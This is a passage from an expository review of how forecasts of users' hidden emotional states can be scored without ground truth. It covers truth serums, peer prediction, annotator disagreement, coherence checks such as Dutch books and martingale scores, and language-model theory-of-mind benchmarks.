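Related methods are designed to encourage honest answers when nobody can check them. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a method that asks each person to give an answer and predict how others will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share, so answers that are more common than predicted score higher. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

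Suppose 30% of users say they are lonely, but the average prediction was 20%. Answering "lonely" earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and answering "not lonely" earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. A lonely person's own loneliness is evidence that loneliness is common. People who are not lonely lack that evidence and will tend to underestimate how common it is. The lonely person should therefore expect "lonely" to be a more common answer than predicted, even if they believe that most people will answer "not lonely".

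The truth serum rewards sincere answers, even when they are wrong. A user who is angry but believes they are calm does best by saying "calm". The reward also has to outweigh the user's reasons to lie, and a few points or dollars will not persuade someone to answer truthfully if they fear that a "yes" will bring the police.

Asking observers to predict each other's answers can still help with shared misreadings, provided some observers notice the mistake. If 60% of readers see gratitude in a message and 40% see sarcasm, a majority vote gives gratitude. But readers who spot the sarcasm may expect most others to miss it. If the average prediction for "sarcasm" is only 25%, that answer is more popular than predicted, and a rule that picks the "surprisingly popular" answer gives sarcasm. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea that produces probabilities. On seven datasets it did slightly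 worse overall than averaging people's forecasts (0.211 against 0.205), because it did much worse on art prices, despite doing better on state capitals.

*Peer prediction* scores people by how their answers relate to other people's answers, so it doesn't require knowing the truth. In its original form, honesty is the best strategy only if the others are honest too. If everyone else calls every message "grateful", a person can score higher by doing the same. Liu and Chen cite experiments in which people settled on dishonest patterns more often than on honest ones. With surrogate scores, honesty is the best strategy even if the others are dishonest, as long as each person treats all cases alike and the others' answers contain some information.

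Most peer prediction scores measure how strongly a person's answers correlate with other people's. In Wang and colleagues' tests, such scores were about as good as surrogate scores for selecting accurate forecasters. But they are on a different scale from the Brier score, so they can help rank systems but don't measure how far a system's 70% forecasts are from the truth. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many methods proposed since Prelec's and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and use.

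### Scoring against an average forecast

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) replaces the missing outcome with an estimated probability, *t*. The penalty for reporting *r* is then (*r* − *t*)². When the true chance is *p* and *t* is right on average, the expected penalty is (*r* − *p*)² plus the variance of *t*, so the best report is still *p*. If *t* is 10 percentage points too low on average, the best report is also 10 points too low.

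They took *t* from the average forecast of the crowd, made more extreme. If the average is *a*, then

*t* = *a*² / [*a*² + (1 − *a*)²],

which turns 70% into 84%. The reason for doing this is that people with separate pieces of evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. If they all have the same evidence, the adjustment makes the estimate too extreme.

The researchers tested the method on 98 questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament by trying to tell which of two forecasters was better. After 30 questions, scores based on the crowd identified the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the crowd-based scores did slightly better than the outcome-based ones, presumably because a probability is less noisy than a single yes or no.

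The amount of adjustment, however, came from earlier seasons of the tournament, in which the outcomes were known. A company that averaged several models' forecasts of distress would have no such outcomes to use. If the models had all forecast 70% because of the same misleading message, squaring the odds as the formula does would raise the mistaken forecast to 84%.

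## States that are graded, disputed or unclear to the person

An observer can be wrong about a user's distress only if there is a fact about whether the user is distressed, and often this is unclear. Frustration comes in degrees, so a user may be neither clearly frustrated nor clearly calm. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a message is angry. A user who has just closed the chat may not know whether they were satisfied with it. Each of these problems changes what a 70% forecast could mean.

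### States that come in degrees

Suppose frustration runs from 0 to 10 and a system reports that a user is "70% frustrated". This could mean there is a 70% chance that the user's frustration is above some cut-off, or that their frustration is at level 7. Only the first is a forecast, and the difference affects what a company should do. "50% frustrated" could describe 100 users who are all at level 5, or 100 users of whom half are at 0 and half are at 10. A brief apology might suit everyone in the first group, but it would suit no one in the second.

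A cut-off turns a graded state into a yes-or-no question, but calibration then depends on where the cut-off is set. If 40% of users are above level 3 and 10% are above level 7, a system that reports 40% for everyone is perfectly calibrated for the first cut-off and 30 percentage points too high for the second.

A system can avoid the choice by giving a probability for each level. The *ranked probability score*, which meteorologists use for amounts of rain, is then the average of the Brier scores at every cut-off. The table compares two forecasts for a user whose frustration turns out to be severe.

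| | None | Mild | Severe | Brier's 1950 score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| System B | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Brier's original score treats the levels as unrelated categories, so it gives the systems the same score. The ranked score favours system A, which gave a probability of 1 that the user was at least mildly frustrated. Like the Brier score, the ranked score rewards honest probabilities. But calculating it still requires a true level, and two users who both answer "7" may not be equally frustrated.

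### Votes as outcomes

Suppose ten competent observers read a message and seven say the writer is angry. If the company picks one of these votes at random as the outcome, the expected penalty for reporting *r* is (*r* − 0.7)² + 0.21, so the best report is 70%. If it uses the vote share as the outcome, the 0.21 disappears but the best report is still 70%. If it uses the majority verdict, the outcome is always "angry" and the best report is 100%.

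| Report | Against a random vote | Against the vote share | Against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | **0.21** | **0** | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.09 | **0** |

The observers are usually a sample from a larger pool. If a share *v* of the pool would say "angry" and the company asks *n* of them, the expected penalty against the sample's vote share is

(*r* − *v*)² + *v*(1 − *v*)/*n*.

With *v* = 0.7 and five observers, even a perfect forecast of the pool's share has an expected penalty of 0.042. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a cyberbullying study with five labels per comment, notes that a model with perfect knowledge of the pool could not match five sampled labels exactly.

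A vote share also doesn't show how sure the observers are. In one group, seven people may be certain that the writer is angry and three certain that the writer is calm. In another, all ten may think there is a 70% chance that the writer is angry. The average probability of anger is 70% in both groups, but if everyone has to vote, 70% of the first group and all of the second vote "angry". *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) therefore treats annotation as a kind of measurement and separates disagreement between annotators from each annotator's confidence and reliability.

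### A person whom others misread

Suppose a writer is certainly angry but three in ten readers miss it. Then 70% of readers vote "angry", although the probability that the writer is angry is 100%. A system that correctly reports 100% gets a worse expected Brier score than one that reports 70% if both are scored against a randomly chosen reader's vote. Seven in ten readers could also vote "angry" because they mistake a calm writer's blunt style for anger.

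The table shows what a forecaster who knew everything would report for three different quantities.

| | Angry writer, 7 of 10 see anger | Calm writer, 7 of 10 see anger | Angry writer, 3 of 10 see anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the writer is angry | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Share of readers who say "angry" | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Probability that the majority says "angry" | 100% | 100% | 0% |

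Observers' votes are evidence about whether a writer is angry, but the share who vote "angry" can differ greatly from the probability of anger. The weight of the votes depends on how often observers say "angry" about angry writers and about calm ones. Suppose 20% of writers are angry, and observers say "angry" for 70% of angry writers and 10% of calm ones. If their errors are independent, seven "angry" votes out of ten multiply the odds of anger by (0.7/0.1)⁷ × (0.3/0.9)³, or about 30,500, which raises the probability from 20% to above 99.9%. If the observers instead say "angry" for 95% of angry writers and 60% of calm ones, the same votes lower the probability from 20% to about 1%.

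A handwritten digit may have been meant as a "7" even though most other people see a "1", as Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) point out in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They had 480 people relabel images of digits, with about six people per image. Some images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose labels record what the writer was asked to write. The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the MNIST images.

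Models scored about 3 percentage points higher against the new labels than the old ones on the images that annotators disagreed about. Pavlovic and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the old labels. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict what people see, but if the goal is to know what the writer meant, the new labels would be the wrong ones.

Their other images had no writer, because software made them by blending two digits. The annotators' majority disagreed with the software's label for about a third of these. Because no one intended to write a particular digit, people's answers are arguably all there is to predict. A user's message is more like the handwritten digit, because someone wrote it and may have been angry at the time.

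### The case against calibrating to the majority

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that comparing forecasts with majority labels penalises a model for representing disagreement correctly. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model that reports the exact share of people who would choose each answer should count as perfectly calibrated.
2. The answer to which it gives the highest probability is always the majority's answer, so its accuracy against majority labels is 100%.
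3. Where people disagree, its average confidence is below 100%.
4. The usual calibration error compares accuracy with confidence, so it classes this model as underconfident.

In the ChaosNLI dataset, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one pair, they had to judge whether an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom is sewing, and they split 35, 31 and 34 across the three answers. A hypothetical model with access to all the votes had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25 against the majority labels. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model that had seen none of the votes, had an ECE of 0.14.

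*Temperature scaling*, a standard correction, adjusts a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. It cut RoBERTa's error to 0.03, but only reduced the average distance between its probabilities and the vote shares from 0.26 to 0.22. ChaosNLI uses sentences selected because they divided earlier annotators, so the discrepancy would be smaller on ordinary text.

The first step of the argument is open to dispute because the hypothetical model reports vote shares, while the test requires the probability that the majority will choose a given answer. A model could correctly report that probability as 100% when the vote share is 70%. The example therefore shows that a test must use the quantity that the forecasts are about, but not that this quantity is always the vote share.

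Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the vote shares for each text separately. This is much stricter than calibration, because a model that gives every text the average vote share is calibrated to the votes but fails this test on almost every text. They also describe their distance measure as a proper scoring rule. For two answers, it equals the absolute error, |*r* − *v*|, which works when *v* is the exact vote share. But if the company has only one vote per text, absolute error rewards exaggerated probabilities.

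There may be no single share of readers who see a given emotion in a text, because the share can differ between populations. If 90% of readers in one group and 50% in another see anger, the overall share is 70% only in an audience with equal numbers of both.

### What the label distribution stands for

The main question in the debate about disagreement is whether the votes measure something else or are themselves what the model should predict. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes researchers who try to resolve disagreement, for instance by majority vote, from those who, like her, embrace it. She prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all hold. She contrasts variation with error, such as a slip of attention, and accepts that telling the two apart remains an important challenge.

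Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the ground truth, not a noisy estimate of it. They trained classifiers for sentence inference, politeness and ambiguous pictures on either majority labels or *soft labels*, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. Soft labels reduced the distance between the classifiers' predictions and the annotators' distribution by 32% on average, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

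These results show that soft labels help a model predict votes. They do not establish what the ground truth is, because a model trained on majority labels would do worse at predicting votes even if the votes were only noisy measurements of a fact. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that the experiment also lacked a useful control, *label smoothing*, which moves a fixed amount of probability from the majority answer to the others without using the individual votes. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the votes rather than from making the model less confident in general.

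In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) define the "true label" as the answer of a randomly chosen annotator and use temperature scaling to adjust trained models to match it. One artificial example had two groups of clear cases and a third group between them, where answers split 70 to 30. Adjusting the model to majority labels reduced its calibration error against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised its error against randomly chosen answers from 6.26% to 9.64%.

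They also used real votes on small photographs (about 51 people per photograph) and on ChaosNLI. The table gives the ECE against random votes for one model on each dataset.

| Labels used for the adjustment | Photographs | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| All votes | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| One random vote per case | 1.45% | 2.82% |
| Majority labels with smoothing | 1.57% | 4.16% |

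One vote per case was enough because temperature scaling estimates a single number from thousands of cases, so chance variation in the votes averages out. A company could therefore calibrate a system to vote shares without paying ten people to read each message. Smoothing did somewhat worse on ChaosNLI but almost as well on the photographs, so lower confidence in general accounted for much of the improvement there.

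Tao and colleagues are less convincing when they say that different dermatologists may legitimately classify the same skin lesion as malignant or benign, and call this disagreement irreducible uncertainty in the task. A biopsy can often settle whether a lesion is malignant, and a vote of 7 to 3 among dermatologists does not make it 70% malignant. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), which had models answer questions about chest X-rays, likewise assumes that the probability that an answer is correct is the percentage of votes for it, though it mentions statistical estimates of the truth as an alternative.

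In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) explain that a model's 50/50 split between two answers may mean either that people are evenly divided or that the model has no idea. They therefore recommend using the model's probabilities for the variation between people, and a separate estimate for the chance that the model is wrong. For example, a system could report that "about 70% of readers would see anger, and the writer is 95% likely to be angry". Readers' votes can test only the first of these numbers.

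The vote share is therefore a suitable target for forecasts of perceived emotion, but not of felt emotion. The three readers who missed the writer's anger were wrong about what the writer felt. They may have read carefully and given their best judgement, in which case their mistake was not an attention slip, the example Plank gives.

### Whether language models can predict the votes

Language models are not yet good at predicting how people will split over which emotion a text expresses. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open-weight models label 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each. They compared each model's distribution of labels with the human annotators', on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The four models scored between 0.45 and 0.59. A much smaller model trained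 on the same collection of comments scored 0.30.

The models' answers varied slightly more on comments that people disagreed about, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for the trained model. Only three to five people had labelled each comment, so the human distributions were rough estimates and even a perfect model would not have scored 0. Asking a model the same question 40 times measures how much its answers vary, which may differ from the probability it would state.

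*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) suggests that the match may be poor because developers optimise models to predict majority labels. In the study by Inoshita and colleagues, correcting the probabilities afterwards reduced the distance by at most 14%. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, by contrast, a correction with 12 adjustable numbers halved one measure of the distance, from 0.294 to 0.144, for a model that had already learned the cyberbullying task from majority labels.

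### People who are unsure of their own state

A user who answers "I'm not sure" to a question about their feelings may have a feeling they cannot identify, or may know exactly how they feel but be unsure whether the feeling is strong enough to count as frustration. With an intention, there may be nothing to identify yet. A smoker who has not decided whether to quit does not have a hidden intention to quit, though there may still be a 30% chance that they will quit.

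How a company counts "not sure" answers can decide whether its system looks calibrated. Suppose 100 users each get a 50% forecast of frustration, and 40 answer "yes", 40 "no" and 20 "not sure". The observed share is 40% if the company counts the unsure users as not frustrated, 60% if it counts them as frustrated and 50% if it leaves them out. Pavlovic and colleagues faced this choice with their digits and tried giving "unsure" either the same weight as "yes" or half of it, but neither weight follows from the annotators' answers.

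A cleaner solution is to forecast the user's answer, for example 40% "yes", 40% "no" and 20% "not sure", and score all three probabilities with Brier's original formula. Because this forecasts only what the user will say, a good score would not show how many of the 20 unsure users were frustrated.

### Predicting how sure other people are

A person's uncertainty can also be the hidden state that a system has to estimate. A tutor, for example, needs to know how sure a student is of an answer. Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, tried to test whether language models can estimate how sure people are of their own satisfaction or liking. They used eight models and three collections of dialogues:

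- In CaSiNo, pairs of people negotiated over food, water and firewood for a camping trip, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.
- In CANDOR, strangers talked by video, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each other and how much they thought the other person liked them.
- In MultiWOZ, people used a booking service in which another person played the computer. Crowd-workers later read the dialogues and rated how satisfied the user seemed.

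None of these people stated how sure they were, so Sicilia and Alikhani converted each rating into a probability. To do this, they changed the question from whether a speaker was satisfied to whether the speaker was more satisfied "than would occur by chance". The probability for a rating *m* is the share of all ratings in the collection that are lower than *m*.

Suppose 20% of participants choose 3 or less, 30% choose 4 and 50% choose 5. Someone who chooses 4 gets a probability of 20%, even though they may have no doubt that they are satisfied. Someone who chooses 5 gets 50%, and nobody can get more than that, however sure they are.

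The result is the probability that a randomly chosen rating is lower than this one, so it shows where the speaker's rating ranks. It does not measure how likely the speaker is to be satisfied or how sure the speaker is. A service could make all its users happier without changing any of these numbers, as long as the users' ratings stayed in the same order.

The models, however, had to rate certainty, such as how certain a speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 10, that they liked the other person more than would occur by chance. In one CANDOR example, Llama 3.1 70B's answer corresponded to 90%, while the speaker's rating ranked at 27%. If most participants gave high ratings, the speaker may well have liked the other person despite the low rank, which would be consistent with the model's answer.

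This mismatch probably explains part of why the models then scored so poorly. Sicilia and Alikhani measured the share of variance that the predictions explained, which is 0% for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. The models' unadjusted answers scored −370%, so their squared errors were 4.7 times those from always predicting the average. Rescaling the answers with a straight line fitted to 100 examples raised the score to 1.5%. The original answers had a correlation of only 0.14 with the converted ratings, so this kind of rescaling could not have raised the score much further.

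The table gives the results after rescaling for the seven models that answered the prompts directly. The eighth model supplied text features for a separate statistical method.

| Dialogues | Source of the ratings | Average variance explained | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANDOR | Speakers | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| CaSiNo | Speakers | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| MultiWOZ | Crowd-workers | 4.2% | 6.8% |

The best result was GPT-4o's on MultiWOZ, the only collection in which the speakers had not rated themselves. Sicilia and Alikhani suggest that customers have good reason to reveal whether they are satisfied, while negotiators hide their aims and strangers are polite. But the crowd-workers who rated the customers' satisfaction had only the text, as the models did, so GPT-4o may have been predicting how satisfied a customer would seem to a reader.

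For CANDOR, the researchers could also calculate a human score, because each speaker had guessed how much the other liked them. These guesses explained 2.7% of the variance after rescaling. The paper's conclusion gives the models' best result as 1%, which matches the best of the larger models, but the smaller Mixtral 8x7B reached 2.3% when the researchers averaged ten of its answers. The speakers had seen and heard each other for the whole conversation, while the models got less than half of an average transcript, so the comparison does not show that models are nearly as good as people. The low human score suggests that it is hard for anyone to judge how much strangers like each other.

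Sicilia and Alikhani also introduced *false uncertainty*, the difference *P* − *p* between a person's forecast and the true probability. Unlike the squared difference in the expected Brier score, it shows whether the forecast was too high or too low. In CANDOR, *P* comes from one speaker's guess about how much the other likes them, and *p* comes from the other speaker's own rating. If the guess ranks at 30% and the rating at 80%, the false uncertainty is −50 percentage points.

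Predicting this difference was harder still. The best method explained 0.3% of the variance, and the others did worse than always predicting the average. The models' predictions clustered near zero, as they would if people usually knew how much others liked them, but the actual differences varied widely.

Rating certainty still helped with a simpler task, predicting whether both negotiators were satisfied. Llama 3 8B was right 60.5% of the time when it answered yes or no, and 65.5% of the time when it first rated certainty from 1 to 10.

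All of these models are now obsolete, and later work on the same conversations did better on a related task. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) had a model read CANDOR calls and predict how much each pair liked each other on average. Across 355 pairs, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the real ratings, compared with 0.24 for a model that used only questionnaires. The correlation fell to 0.09 when the researchers substituted another pair's conversation, so the model was using what the two people had said. This target is easier to predict than the one in the 2025 study because an average of two ratings is less noisy than a single rating.

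However, a rank correlation does not test probabilities. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) also uses rank correlation, and a measure of agreement, to compare models' ratings of 1,636 CANDOR conversations with the speakers' survey answers. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), on how models represent people's beliefs about other people's beliefs, leaves uncertain beliefs for future work. Few studies have tested whether current models can give calibrated estimates of how sure someone is.

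### Whether there is always a fact

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that to have a belief or intention is, roughly, to behave in ways that others can reliably predict by attributing it. In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", he accepted that two interpreters might attribute substantially different beliefs to the same person and both predict that person's behaviour well. He argued that in that case there might be no deeper fact about which interpretation is right.

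Suppose a user often talks about quitting smoking but never sets a date. One interpreter says the user intends to quit but lacks willpower, and another says the user only wants to want to quit. If both interpretations fit everything the user has done and would do, then on Dennett's view nothing makes "this user intends to quit" true or false, and a 70% forecast of it has no outcome to be scored against.

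Calibration could still make sense for a group in which only some cases are like this. Suppose 100 users each get a 70% forecast, and 60 clearly intend to quit, 25 clearly do not and 15 are indeterminate. Depending on how one classifies the 15, the share who intend to quit is between 60% and 75%, and the Brier score is between 0.19 and 0.25. A system that reported 90% for all 100 would score worse under every classification. But there would be no definite answer to whether a system that reported 65% was better than one that reported 72%, because 65% scores better if the share is 60% and 72% scores better if it is 75%.

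A realist would reply that the interpreters just lack the evidence to tell which interpretation is right. Jerry Fodor, one of Dennett's main opponents, held that beliefs and intentions are representations in the mind that cause behaviour. On this view, two interpretations could predict the same behaviour even though only one described its actual cause. The realist can add that distress hurts whether or not anyone interprets it correctly.

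Sophie Rottenberg's therapist may have had an interpretation that fitted everything she said in their sessions but was still wrong. Dennett could agree, because that interpretation did not fit her messages to ChatGPT. His claim concerns interpretations that fit all of a person's behaviour, including what they would do in other circumstances. The case doesn't refute him, but it shows that disagreement between observers with limited evidence is a poor reason to conclude that there is no fact about the person's state. The realist's position seems stronger for severe distress than for a half-formed intention to quit smoking.

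Some realists also believe that there is a fact of the matter in borderline cases. Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. If so, a user at level 5 either is or isn't frustrated, and a forecaster that knows the user's exact level could still say 50% because it doesn't know where the boundary lies. Since nobody could ever find out whether the user is frustrated, the company would still have to choose its own cut-off to calculate a score.

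## Checking coherence and later behaviour instead of the state

Some faults in a forecast are visible even if nobody can determine whether the user was distressed. A system may give probabilities that don't add up to 100%, such as a 70% chance that a user is distressed and a 50% chance that the same user is not. The company can also observe what the user does next, and may find that it differs from what the forecasts implied.

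### Forecasts that contradict each other

Forecasts are *coherent* if they obey the rules of probability. If exactly one of several states must be present, their probabilities have to add up to 1. Anger and sadness can occur together, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 1. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) also requires that a paraphrase of a question get the same answer as the original.

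The traditional argument for coherence uses bets. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability that a user is distressed and a 50% probability that they are not. It should be willing to pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the user is distressed, and 50 cents for one that returns a dollar if they are not. It then spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts about stock returns. Irrelevant details in the question could increase that profit tenfold.

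Removing a contradiction between two forecasts can improve their combined Brier score even if nobody knows the truth. If an AI system gives a 70% chance that a user is distressed and a 50% chance that they are not, changing the forecasts to 60% and 40% lowers the sum of their squared errors whatever the user feels. The sum falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the user is distressed, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if they are not. The gain is small and applies only to the two forecasts together. If the user is distressed, the forecast of distress itself gets worse.

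Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten such checks to forecasts of news events. Forecasters that contradicted themselves less tended to have better Brier scores, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. But when they built a forecaster that removed its own contradictions, it improved only on the checks they had designed it to pass, and its forecasts became no more accurate. Coherence may therefore be a sign of a capable model without causing its accuracy.

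*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that a model's answers to two questions in separate sessions can contradict each other without breaking the rules of probability, because each session has its own context. But if the probability depends on the wording of the question, a company can't treat it as the system's estimate of the user's state.

### Present and later estimates

A coherent forecaster cannot expect its estimate to move in a particular direction. Suppose a system puts the chance that a user is distressed at 30% and is about to ask how they slept. It expects a 40% chance of hearing "badly", which would raise its estimate to 60%, and a 60% chance of hearing "well", which would lower it to 10%. The average of the later estimates is

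0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%,

the same as the present one. If "well" would lower the estimate only to 20%, the average would be 36%, and the system should say 36% now. The same holds one step later. If the user says "badly", the estimates that could follow their next message must average 60%. This is the *martingale property*.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether the probabilities given by seven recent models obeyed the law of total probability. The models had to infer a hidden variable from records, and Potash could calculate every correct probability exactly. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average discrepancies of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or about 2 and 3 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Within each model, larger discrepancies went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Nearly all the models passed simpler checks,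 such as whether probabilities add up to 1, so those checks no longer distinguish much between good and bad systems.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for violations of the martingale property in models' written reasoning. They compared a model's estimate before and after reasoning on many questions, and fitted a straight line:

change in estimate = *M* × first estimate + constant.

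The slope *M* is the *Martingale Score*, and it should be close to zero. Suppose first estimates of 30% fall to 25% on average, while first estimates of 70% rise to 75%. The changes differ by 10 points and the first estimates by 40, so *M* is 0.25. He and colleagues call a positive score *belief entrenchment*, because the model's estimates tend to move further toward the answer it first rated more likely.

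They tested six models, all now old, on future events, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference had accepted a paper. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and judged how strongly it supported each answer. When models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 per step of reasoning for events, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. But when two copies of a model debated future events, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

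For events, set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. At a Martingale Score of zero, the Brier score was typically slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get, and at 0.04 it was worse. He et al. could not show this relationship for the papers, which they attribute to noise in acceptance decisions. Labels for distress are at least as noisy, so a company probably couldn't confirm the relationship for distress either.

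A positive score can also come from reasoning that improves the estimates. If 25% of the users in the first group above and 75% of those in the second really are distressed, the first estimates were too close to 50% and the later ones are exactly right, but *M* is still 0.25. The system violated the martingale property because its first estimates were wrong, and training it to stop changing them would make it less accurate.

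He and colleagues call the martingale property the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, citing Molavi (2021), *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*. Molavi's main result is less favourable to the test, because observed beliefs have to satisfy the property only if the forecaster is right about how often each kind of evidence occurs. Without that assumption, and if the forecaster ruled nothing out at the start, any pattern of changes on a yes-or-no question fits Bayesian updating from some set of prior beliefs. Asking the system whether it expects its estimates to have the property wouldn't help because, as *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024) notes, a Bayesian with a mistaken model still expects them to.

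### From states to actions and back

Amanda Royka, a psychologist at Yale, and her colleagues have proposed a coherence test for mental states. If a system has a single account of how states cause behaviour, its predictions of actions from states should be consistent with its inferences of states from actions. Suppose a system estimates that half of all users are frustrated, and that 60% of frustrated users and 20% of the others end the chat early. By Bayes' rule, these estimates imply that a user who ends the chat early has a 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 75% chance of being frustrated. If the system gives 40% when asked for this probability directly, at least one of its estimates is wrong.

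Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tried this with a character who wants fruit and can open a nearby box or a basket fifty steps away. They asked GPT-4o which container the character would open under each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, likes and actual contents. Then they told it which container the character had opened and asked for the beliefs, the likes or both. A second version replaced the containers with two films, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90.

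GPT-4o's predictions of actions mostly resembled a human's, but its inferences did not fit those predictions. An earlier report, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives correlations for the film version between the inferences that Bayes' rule required and the ones the model made. They were 0.57 for likes, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together. The model passed an easier test, which asked only whether the inferred state would lead it to predict the observed action, 81% to 89% of the time. Passing this test is weaker evidence of coherence because many different states lead to the same action.

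The strict test also requires a prior probability for each belief and preference. If the researchers' priors differ from the model's, the two sets of answers can disagree even if the model's account of behaviour is consistent. The researchers tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

### Coherent and always wrong

A forecaster that reports a 0% chance of distress for every distressed user and 100% for every calm one has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Yet its probabilities for "distressed" and "not distressed" add up to 1, it gives the same answer when the question is paraphrased, and its Martingale Score is zero because its estimates never change.

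It can also pass Royka's test if it swaps the two words everywhere. It would then predict that "calm" users cry and ask for help, and infer from crying that a user is "calm". The researchers deliberately allowed this, because they wanted the test to recognise consistent accounts of the mind that differ from the human one. Coherence therefore doesn't show that any of its claims about users are right, although incoherence does prove that something is wrong.

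### Forecasting what the user does next

A company can bring in outside evidence by replacing the claim "this user is frustrated" with "this user will rephrase the request in the next turn". It can then check the forecast against the next turn and calculate an ordinary Brier score. The score is easiest to interpret if the forecast did not affect the chatbot's reply.

To turn a probability that a user is frustrated into a probability that they will rephrase, the system needs to know how often frustrated users and other users rephrase. If 50% of frustrated users and 10% of the others do, a 70% chance of frustration implies a 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38% chance of rephrasing. Suppose only 22% of the users given a 70% chance of frustration rephrase. It may be that only 30% of them were frustrated, or that 70% were but frustrated users rephrase 27% of the time instead of 50%. The Brier score for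 rephrasing shows that the 38% was wrong, but not which of the numbers used to calculate it need to change.

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested the two steps separately, using conversations between people in counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In the first task, a model read part of a conversation and chose one of four options for each of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge and trust. In the second, it saw only a description of those six states and had to choose which of four continuations came next. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and the wrong continuations, and people reviewed them. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three kinds of conversation for four of the 14 models.

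| Model | Inferring the states | Choosing the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% |

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) had already found a gap between inferring mental states and predicting behaviour in short stories. The gap in DialToM is very large. Guessing would score 25%, so a lack of information can't explain a score of 10%. A model that scores this low is favouring the wrong options, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote continuations that match the descriptions more neatly than real people's do. When the wrong options came from unrelated conversations instead, GPT-5 scored 62% to 95%.

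Yadav and colleagues reply that the task is solvable. A professional counsellor got 20 out of 20 questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro and a co-author with expertise in coding dialogue each got 80%. But these were the clearer questions, because the human checkers had agreed well enough to keep only 54% of the continuation questions. None of the 14 models is current, and the newest flagship models may do much better.

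DialToM's design is still useful. A model that sees only the states has to use them to choose the continuation, when it could otherwise guess from the conversation's topic. The benchmark counts correct choices, so it doesn't measure calibration, but a company could ask for a probability for each continuation and apply Brier's original formula. A model that gave each of the four options 25% would score 0.75.

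### Learning states from actions alone

Behaviour can also replace labels in training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small models to infer what a person is trying to do, without telling them the person's goal. The model watches the person's actions, proposes several possible goals and gives each a probability *q*. A planning program or another language model then estimates *L*, how likely those actions would be if the person had that goal, and *π*, how plausible the goal was to begin with. The reward is

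Σ *q* × ln(*L* × *π*) − Σ *q* × ln *q*.

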